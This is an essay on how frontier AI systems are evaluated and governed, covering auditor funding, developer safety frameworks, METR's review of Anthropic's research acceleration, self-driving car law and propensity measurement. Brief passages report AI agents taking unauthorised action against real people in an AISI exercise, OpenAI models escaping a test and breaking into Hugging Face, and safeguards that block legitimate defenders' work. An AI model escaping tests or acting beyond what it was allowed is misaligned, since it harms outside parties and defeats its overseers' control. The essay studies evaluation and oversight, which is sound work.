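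The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of payment. Measuring a chimney's emissions is also simpler than assessing an AI model. Still, a regulator could copy all three changes by collecting a fee from developers, assigning the auditors itself and paying for some repeat tests. Neither the EU Code nor the White House accord works this way. Publicly funded testers such as AISI avoid the payment problem, but they still need the developer's goodwill for access.

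Few people are qualified to do this work. Evaluators need specialists in the risk being tested and people who can get a model to perform at its best, and developers want to hire many of the same people. Even AISI, which is unusually large for a government tester, brought in SpecterOps and the NCSC for one network. The companies in the White House accord set themselves a four-week deadline to find auditors.

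Tests also become outdated quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling in under five months by February 2026, and faster since. At that rate, by the time a test that takes five months to build is ready, models can handle tasks at least twice as long as when the work began. Running Zero Energy was cheap compared with the work of building a test. Its 23 successful runs would have cost about $6,700 in total if each had cost the median amount for its model. Most of the expense lies in designing and building a test, so evaluators benefit from sharing software and designs. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

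### Whether access should be compulsory

Developers and their trade associations have resisted requirements for outside evaluation. In 2025, while experts were drafting the EU Code, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, criticised the draft's external risk assessments as burdensome and said other parts threatened trade secrets. A company may also lose customers to a rival while it waits for an evaluator.

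The security objection is harder to dismiss. Compulsory access would give more organisations powerful models, sometimes without safeguards, and some would protect them badly. Even a well-resourced evaluator can lose control of a test. In an incident report, AISI said that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its exercises, which involved seven models and 122 runs. AISI has since strengthened its testing environment and says that work remains.

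This is a good argument for licensing evaluators and setting strict security rules, but a weaker one for leaving access to the developers. Evaluators could work on the developer's premises or in a secure government facility, so the model never leaves a protected system. Keeping tests inside the company does not remove the danger, since OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July.

In December 2026, Burnham called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage their risks. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, argued in response that Britain should not need the developers' permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. While access remains voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse to give that evaluator its next model, and the evaluator knows this when writing the report.

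## How test results decide whether a system is released

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework, and that the company planned to release the model soon. The two statements are compatible because, in the frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, a capability threshold is a level of capability that triggers a duty. The duty is usually to add protection, and the developer has to hold the model back only if that protection falls short.

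After testing a model, a developer applying such a framework therefore decides whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold, and then whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. A standard of competence is simpler, because if a medical assistant reaches the pass mark on a sound test, the health service has most of what it needs to decide on release.

### What a low score proves

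A developer has to show that a system passes tests of competence but fails tests of dangerous capabilities, and careless testing can also make a system fail. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing for dangerous capabilities and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic (2026) still lists this in the public history of its safety policy, along with its view that the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low.

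Stronger models make the problem worse. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. By August, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026).

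When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the developer's default. OpenAI has mostly assumed the worst. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical. When early results for a later model looked worrying, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and began strengthening its safeguards without waiting for confirmation. In February, Anthropic similarly wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had judged the model to be below the threshold that required one.

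A developer that treats a harmless model as dangerous under this default will block some legitimate work. OpenAI warned Astra's users, including professional network defenders, to expect this.

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Below each one, the company sets an alert threshold, low enough that a model should reach it before reaching the critical level between one full assessment and the next. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they think the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the alert threshold.

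The buffer between the alert threshold and the dangerous level has to be at least as wide as the progress a company makes between assessments, and progress can be abrupt. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. If OpenAI had set the alert threshold at 50 percent and the dangerous level at 70, and had tested every three months, its models would have crossed both between one test and the next. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the buffer looks too thin.

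### From Critical to released

OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser and ran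 commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of the operating system starting from an ordinary user's rights.

A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI extrapolated cautiously from a few hard cases, and a later network test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports its judgement. But with wording this loose, a developer could extrapolate less cautiously when a launch is at stake.

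Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. By then, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had linked the work on safeguards to early signs that Astra might be Critical. The company was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls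 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The case for release rested on the safeguards. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement but not enough by itself, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers that scan for abuse, stricter limits on accounts it considers risky, and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions, among other safeguards. It judged these sufficient together, but didn't estimate the remaining risk or say what level would have been too high. Readers can therefore check the improvement in refusals much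 more easily than the claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

### Three thresholds for AI research

Companies do not all set thresholds for the same dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has none for cyberattacks. But all three leading developers have one for AI that speeds up AI research, because they worry it could make every other danger arrive sooner.

The table gives OpenAI's wording from version 2 of its framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and Anthropic's from July 2026.

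| Company | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Automated tests, followed by deeper studies with experts |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same |
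| Google DeepMind | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", or a model able to replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | Early warning tests, and the company's own rate of progress |
| Anthropic | Models that could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or "double the rate of progress" | The observed or expected trend in overall capability, and a judgement about its cause |

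If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of the speed in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Google DeepMind names no speed, so it would have to decide whether a tripling was "substantial".

"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which a company uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity is much easier and would not be enough to double the rate, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for the training run.

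Google DeepMind has a good reason for using its own research progress as evidence of whether its models can transform that research. With weapons or hacking, outsiders may work much harder than the company's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so the testers have to err on the side of caution. But nobody is likely to try harder than Google to speed up Google's research, so if its models could transform that research, the company should notice. However, only the company would see the change, and it would not see it until after it had happened.

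### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Google DeepMind describes its final step in more detail than most. If a model has reached no threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable. If the model has reached a misuse threshold, the company can still release it after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and that the model's internal data are secure enough against theft. At a Critical Capability Level, the company bases that judgement partly on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe.

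One consideration is what other companies have already released. If an equally capable model with few safeguards is already on the market, a new one adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one company considering one release, but if every developer follows it, the most careless developer sets the standard for the rest. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

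Anthropic made a related argument when it gave up its strictest commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. Anthropic says it remains free to pause, but outsiders have much less to hold a company to when a threshold obliges it to publish a plan rather than to stop.

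Any of these decisions can also rest on safeguards that are not working. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, and revised its earlier risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model's capabilities are fairly stable after training, but its safeguards can fail later without anyone retesting the model.

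### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." A model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other, as Glaser's ranking did for bomber crews. As the best models improve, an older model can fall out of the definition without becoming any less dangerous.

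Because capability is hard to measure early, the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Anyone with the training records can count the operations, even before the model is first tested. But computing power is only an input, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it.

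Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case the evidence is wrong, for example because elicitation was poor or safeguards turn out weaker than expected. They go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it or adding safeguards, and then assess it again.

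The safety margin is a sensible answer to the problem of low scores, because a model just below a tier doesn't automatically pass. But each company sets its own tiers and margin, so two companies that sign the same Code could draw the lines in different places. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same four risks that the Code singles out.

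In August 2026, the US administration introduced a voluntary framework for testing frontier systems but did not publish its metrics. Secrecy is harder to justify for the definition of a dangerous capability level than for test questions, because a government can publish the definition without revealing the questions. Without the metrics, outsiders cannot compare two models' results or tell how close either came to causing concern.

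### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In 2026, Anthropic had to apply its research threshold to a close case. Its models were clearly not about to replace the whole research staff, so the question was whether the rate of progress had doubled. For a doubling to count under the policy, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has actually sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, and the trend must look likely to lead to still faster acceleration.

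The evaluator METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, had already judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk (METR, 2026). The report drew on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied 1.97. The public wording is accurate for that figure, but "about 2" would have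 been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

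#### METR's own estimate

METR published a second, broader study the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given it internal training data, test scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR did not use the unreleased models. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's overall conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

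METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 shows that how fast people feel they are working is a poor guide to the pace of progress.

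The estimate of 1.9 is fragile because saying that progress doubled means assuming that ten points near the top of the index represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The scores may overstate how much progress sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports this objection and a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who noted that the scores were not METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic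 is compared with its rivals. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period, so part of the doubling may reflect a low starting point.

The outcome could depend on the choice of baseline. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI. If that is right, and the speed-up lasted for three generations of models, the baseline should include the faster pace, which is harder to double. METR's comparison with the period up to October 2025 may therefore not be quite the one the policy requires.

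#### Met by expectation

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the figure is above or below the threshold of 2. Anthropic could not use it to prove that the figure was below the threshold, nor could a critic use it to prove that the figure was above. The word "expect" in the policy allowed a decision without such proof.

On 10 November, in an amendment to the papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In the original filing, two weeks earlier, it had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had already happened. The technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment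 was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements about the threshold can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

Allowing forecasts is better than waiting for proof. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is finished, and the models it produced are already helping to build the next ones. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and this one is largely secret. Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. The evidence it redacted from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also included forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, conceded in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development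 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, partly because the details were commercially sensitive.

Meeting the threshold did not stop any work. Anthropic's plans for when it is met include ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development. AI would search these logs for threats from human and AI insiders. Anthropic lists the stricter measures, such as security against the most capable states, among its recommendations for the industry. In the November filing, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications".

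### The careful and competent driver

The companies in these cases set the threshold, interpreted the evidence and decided how to respond. Britain handles self-driving cars differently. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and may do so only if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody watching the road. The government must publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. Parliament required the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

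British courts already compared human drivers with a competent and careful driver. A person commits careless driving by falling below that standard, and dangerous driving by falling far below it. A car that only matched the national accident rate would not meet the standard, because accident figures include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

To test a car against this phrase, engineers have to turn it into situations and numbers. For example, the guidance in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, includes a model of how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. Once the other car has moved noticeably out of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking, a deceleration of 0.774 g.

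Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and the other car cuts in at 40. The gap shrinks by about 6.4 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 3.6 metres before the speeds match. A careful and competent driver could therefore avoid a crash only if the gap was more than about 10 metres when the risk became visible, and in those cases the automated car must avoid one too. Testers can vary the speeds and gaps across thousands of simulated cases and repeat some of them on a track.

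This works well for a car cutting in, but nobody has a comparable formula for reading a police officer's hand signals or guessing whether a child is about to step off the kerb. In such cases, what counts as "careful and competent" remains a matter of judgement.

Accident statistics cannot settle the question before release either. About five people die on British roads for every billion miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car is no worse, its maker would need about 600 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 20 miles an hour, would take about 34 years to cover that distance, and after a major software update it would be unclear whether the test had to start again. Minor collisions are more frequent, so comparing their rates takes less time, but a system that has fewer of them than human drivers do may still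 have rare and deadly faults.

The Act deals with this uncertainty by continuing supervision after release. A company is legally answerable for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government must monitor how these vehicles perform, and it can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The authorisation also specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, so a developer can start with motorways in good weather. A regulator would find it much harder to set such limits for a general-purpose AI model, because people can use it for almost anything.

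Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the system depends on detailed rules that ministers have to write. The government consulted on the safety principles in summer 2025. That June, it announced that it planned to allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

International rules are moving in the same direction. In January 2026, a United Nations working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, and its parent body is due to vote on it in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, have an outside body audit how they manage safety, pass tests on tracks and real roads, and report how their vehicles perform once in use.

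## Measuring what a system tends to do

The standard of a careful and competent driver in British law requires more than skill. A driver with excellent reflexes can still be too bold, or so timid that they stop halfway across a junction. The medical assistant could also show too little caution or too much. It might tell a stroke patient to see a doctor on Monday, or send everyone with a headache to hospital.

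An ability scale cannot show that a system has too much of a tendency, such as caution. In item response theory, the chance of success rises with ability and never falls, because getting better at arithmetic doesn't make anyone worse at sums. If testers scored caution in the same way, an assistant that told every user to go to hospital would get the highest score. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to consider propensities as well as capabilities, so they need a scale that can show excess.

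### A band for each item

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Daniel Romero-Alvarado of the Polytechnic University of Valencia and colleagues, proposes such a scale and illustrates it with a lottery. A system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5, so a system that aims for the highest average payment should take the second. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one chooses the 1 percent chance of $500.

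The propensity here is risk aversion, on a scale from −3 (extreme recklessness) through 0 (neutral) to 3 (extreme caution). Each item has a band, the range of propensities at which a system will probably succeed. The lottery's band runs from −3 to 1. It may be lopsided because choosing the safe option means giving up only $5 on average, which will tempt even a mildly cautious system, while choosing the long shot means giving up $10.

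The width of an item's band shows how strong a tendency a system can have and still get the item right. Suppose a system that likes red has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red a good deal and still choose correctly. A single difficulty number could not describe such items, because an item unrelated to colour and an item that allows no colour preference at all both have bands centred at 0, even though the first band is infinitely wide and the second has zero width.

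### Deriving the curve

The model starts from the logistic curve of the ability model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and uses it twice. If *t* is the system's propensity, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the band, and *a* is the slope, then

P = A × σ(a(t − l)) × σ(a(u − t))

The first curve is close to 0 when the propensity is far below the band, and the second is close to 0 when it is far above. Their product is high only when the propensity is inside the band. The constant *A* sets the height of the hill.

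Leaving *A* at 1 makes the probability of success too low for a system in the middle of the band. For the lottery with a slope of 1, a system exactly in the middle, at −1, would succeed with probability σ(2)², or 78 percent. If the band were only one level wide, that probability would be 39 percent. A narrow band should be easier to miss, but a system in the middle of it has exactly the right tendency and ought to succeed.

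Dividing by the height of the peak fixes the midpoint at 100 percent, but it also raises the curve at the limits, to 63 percent for the lottery. The researchers wanted success at each limit to stay near 50 percent, as it does in the ability model when ability equals difficulty. They therefore also made the curves steeper for narrow bands. With *r* as half the width of the band, the adjusted slope and the constant are

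a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1 / σ(a′r)²

For the lottery, *r* is 2, so the adjusted slope is 1 + 1.65 − 1 = 1.65 and *A* is 1.075. At a propensity of 1, the upper limit, the first curve is at 0.999 and the second is at 0.5, so the chance of success is 1.075 × 0.999 × 0.5, or 54 percent. At a propensity of 2, the second curve falls to 0.16 and the chance of success to 17 percent.

The table compares these results with the same item after somebody removes the upper limit.

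| Risk aversion | Band from −3 to 1 | Lower limit of −3 only |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 17% | 27% |
| −3 | 54% | 50% |
| −1 | 100% | 88% |
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | 54% | 98% |
| 2 | 17% | 99% |

The right-hand column is the ordinary ability model. As the upper limit moves towards infinity, the second curve approaches 1 for any propensity, the adjusted slope returns to *a*, and *A* approaches 1. This leaves σ(a(t − l)), the ability formula with *l* as the difficulty. In this model, an ability is a propensity that a system cannot have too much of, so testers can use the same mathematics for both.

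To measure a system's propensity, testers give it many items with known bands and look for the propensity that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. A system that passes items with an upper limit of 1 and fails those with an upper limit of 0 probably has a propensity between 0 and 1.

A system that fails every item with a band could be far too high or far too low. Ability testing doesn't have this problem, because a system that fails every item there is simply weak. The published estimates seem to include an example. When the researchers told Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, to be as introverted as possible, its estimate was 2.74, near the extraverted end of the scale, with a standard error of only 0.14. The fit may have settled on the wrong side of the bands.

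### Twelve models at seven levels

The researchers tested four propensities: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion or extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. They used 1,412 deliberately easy multiple-choice items, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. In one item, an economist must decide whether to give a journalist a confident forecast about an experimental biomedical technology. GPT-4.1 set the band for each item by starting at 0 and moving outwards, assessing at each level whether a system with that much bias would still choose the right option.

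The twelve models were GPT-4o, o1 and ten open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the current frontier. For each propensity, the researchers gave every model seven system prompts, ranging from an absolute preference in one direction, through neutral, to an absolute preference in the other. They also tested each model without such a prompt.

Measured propensities mostly rose and fell with the levels set in the prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Twelve of those 37 were for colour preference and only four were for introversion. Nemotron's correlation on introversion was 0.12.

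A model can have a high correlation without reaching the level in the prompt. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its measured level rose only from −1.64 to −0.18, so it was still slightly reticent when told to give opinions on everything. Either it resisted the instruction or it was too weak to follow it.

The results without a prompt are more useful for a release decision, but some are very uncertain. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes o1 as leaning towards introversion based on an estimate of −0.94, but the standard error was 1.96, so the data are compatible with a strong tendency in either direction. GPT-4o's estimate for risk aversion was −1.34 with a standard error of only 0.02, but its measure of fit was slightly below zero, which suggests that the bands explained almost nothing about which items GPT-4o got right.

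### Whether propensities improve predictions

Zhou and colleagues had used ratings of how much of each ability an item required to predict whether a model would succeed on it. The new study added the items' propensity bands to those ratings and measured the improvement in prediction by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying passage, so a system that always answers would get half of them wrong. Ten models took the test, prompted to show three different levels of ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. Adding the bands for this propensity raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02 at each level, for example from 0.67 to 0.69. Replacing each band with its midpoint made the predictions slightly worse, which supports using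 two limits per item.

The second test used six ordinary benchmarks, including questions from the American SAT and LSAT exams, none written with propensities in mind. For benchmarks the predictor had not seen in training, the bands raised AUROC by 0.019 on average, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.007), and ten of the twelve models improved. For new items from familiar benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not significant.

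With a gain of 0.019, the predictor orders about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. That is a small gain, but exam questions leave little room for a tendency to matter. The researchers expect propensities to matter more in long tasks, in social settings and when a system acts on its own, but they have not yet tested this.

The gain also shows only that bands contain useful information about items, because the added inputs describe the items and the researchers trained the predictors to forecast the results of particular models. A stronger test would measure a system's propensity on one set of items and use it to predict how the system differs from others on another set.

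### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, all taken from existing research, mostly on people. They include the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), needs such as the need for power, social tendencies such as altruism and Machiavellianism, and ten values, including tradition and security.

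A team with expertise in AI, psychology and psychological testing wrote a rubric for each propensity. The levels in each rubric depend largely on what it takes to override the system's bias. For cooperativeness, a system with a mild bias towards working alone will give up a little efficiency to avoid coordinating with others, but will cooperate to avoid missing a deadline. A system with a strong bias will cooperate only to avoid a disaster such as bankruptcy, and one with an extreme bias may refuse even then.

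GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 items in settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item has a right answer, an answer that expresses the bias and one that is wrong for some other reason. Each is meant to separate two neighbouring levels, and GPT-4o labelled it with the range of levels at which a system should answer correctly. GPT-5.1 later judged the range for each item from the rubric, without seeing GPT-4o's label. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 percent of items, and for 83.2 percent each end of GPT-5.1's range was within one level of the same end of GPT-4o's.

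The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only six stored labels, in equal numbers. Three start at −3 and end at 0, 1 or 2, and the other three are their mirror images. A rater that could recognise only the direction of the bias, and always gave the middle label for that direction, would match exactly in 33.3 percent of cases and be within one level every time, beating GPT-5.1 on both measures.

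The overall figures therefore do not establish that GPT-5.1 can tell a mild bias from a strong one. It apparently can for some propensities, such as cooperativeness, where it matched 62.1 percent of the labels, which that simple rater could not do. But it matched only 6.2 percent for psychopathy, and for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), just over half of its ranges were within one level.

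The lottery's band has a real limit on both sides, but none of the items' stored bands does. Each item tests for too much bias in one direction, much as an ability item tests for too little ability, so only the whole collection can show whether a system's bias falls between two limits. In the lottery, −3 is a limit at which a system starts to fail, but in a stored label it usually means the end of the scale. Researchers who put such a label straight into the formula would predict that a system at −3 fails 46 percent of the time on an item it should get right.

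Romero, Li and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate any system's propensities. They call their comparison a check of internal consistency and acknowledge that there is "no ground truth about the right propensity range". One language model wrote the items and another rated them, so it would be useful to have people rate a sample next, as Zhou and colleagues did for ability.

### Who sets the band

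The right choice in the lottery depends on the chooser's goal. Someone who needs $10 for the last bus home should take the $10, however good the odds on the $30. The rubrics therefore state a goal in many of the examples, such as meeting a deadline or keeping a patient alive, and count whatever best serves that goal as unbiased. This works when everyone accepts the goal, but with values such as tradition or hedonism, people often disagree about the goal itself.

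The band for the medical assistant depends on the goal chosen. Suppose a health service considers a missed stroke 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital. The assistant should then send a patient to hospital whenever the chance of a stroke is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. If another service considers a missed stroke only ten times as bad, because its emergency department is so crowded that needless visits harm other patients, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. An assistant suitably cautious for the first service would be too cautious for the second.

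Whoever writes a capability standard has to make this judgement, and testing cannot replace it. A language model that rates items from a rubric also makes it, though people may not notice. For the medical assistant, doctors and patients should first agree on how bad each mistake would be, and testers can then work out the bands from that. The judgement is easier for some dangerous tendencies. For example, few people would object to a band for deceiving users that has an upper limit near zero and no lower limit.

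### Prompted and trained tendencies

The researchers used the seven prompts to create systems with roughly known tendencies, against which they could check their measurements. But a model's response to a prompt about risk may only reflect its ability to follow instructions. The prompt for strong caution even told the model to take the safer option unless the risky one offered a massive advantage, such as an average value more than twice as high.

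Psychologists distinguish between strong situations, in which norms or rules make nearly everyone act alike, and weak ones, which leave room for people to differ. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to test items that are far too easy or far too hard, because neither shows much about how people differ. A prompt that dictates a decision rule is a strong situation. It can show that scores on the items change when behaviour changes a lot, but it is a poor way to find out how models differ without such instructions.

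Those natural differences were mostly small. Without a biasing prompt, 42 of the 48 estimates were within one level of neutral. The labels in the later battery often disagreed by about a level, and GPT-5.1's errors followed a pattern, so adding items would not cancel them out. A test that easily detects a swing from −3 to 3 may still fail to show which of two products is more cautious.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to produce tendencies without giving instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the Big Five traits, they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and looked for features that distinguished the two. One feature was active for 347 of the 500 conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones.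 After they reworded everything, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature did not depend only on particular words.

When Zhang and colleagues turned such features up or down, the model's choices in new situations shifted in both directions while its answers stayed coherent, and its results on social tasks also changed. This is better evidence of an internal tendency than obedience to a prompt is. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which personality prompts changed how models described themselves much more than what they did.

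The experiment used only one small model (8 billion parameters), and the researchers chose which features to change and by how much. It does not show that ordinary training produces the same kind of tendencies. For a direct comparison, researchers could train some copies of a model to be more or less cautious, prompt other copies to the same measured levels of caution, and check whether matched copies make the same mistakes on unfamiliar tasks.

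### Whether one number is enough

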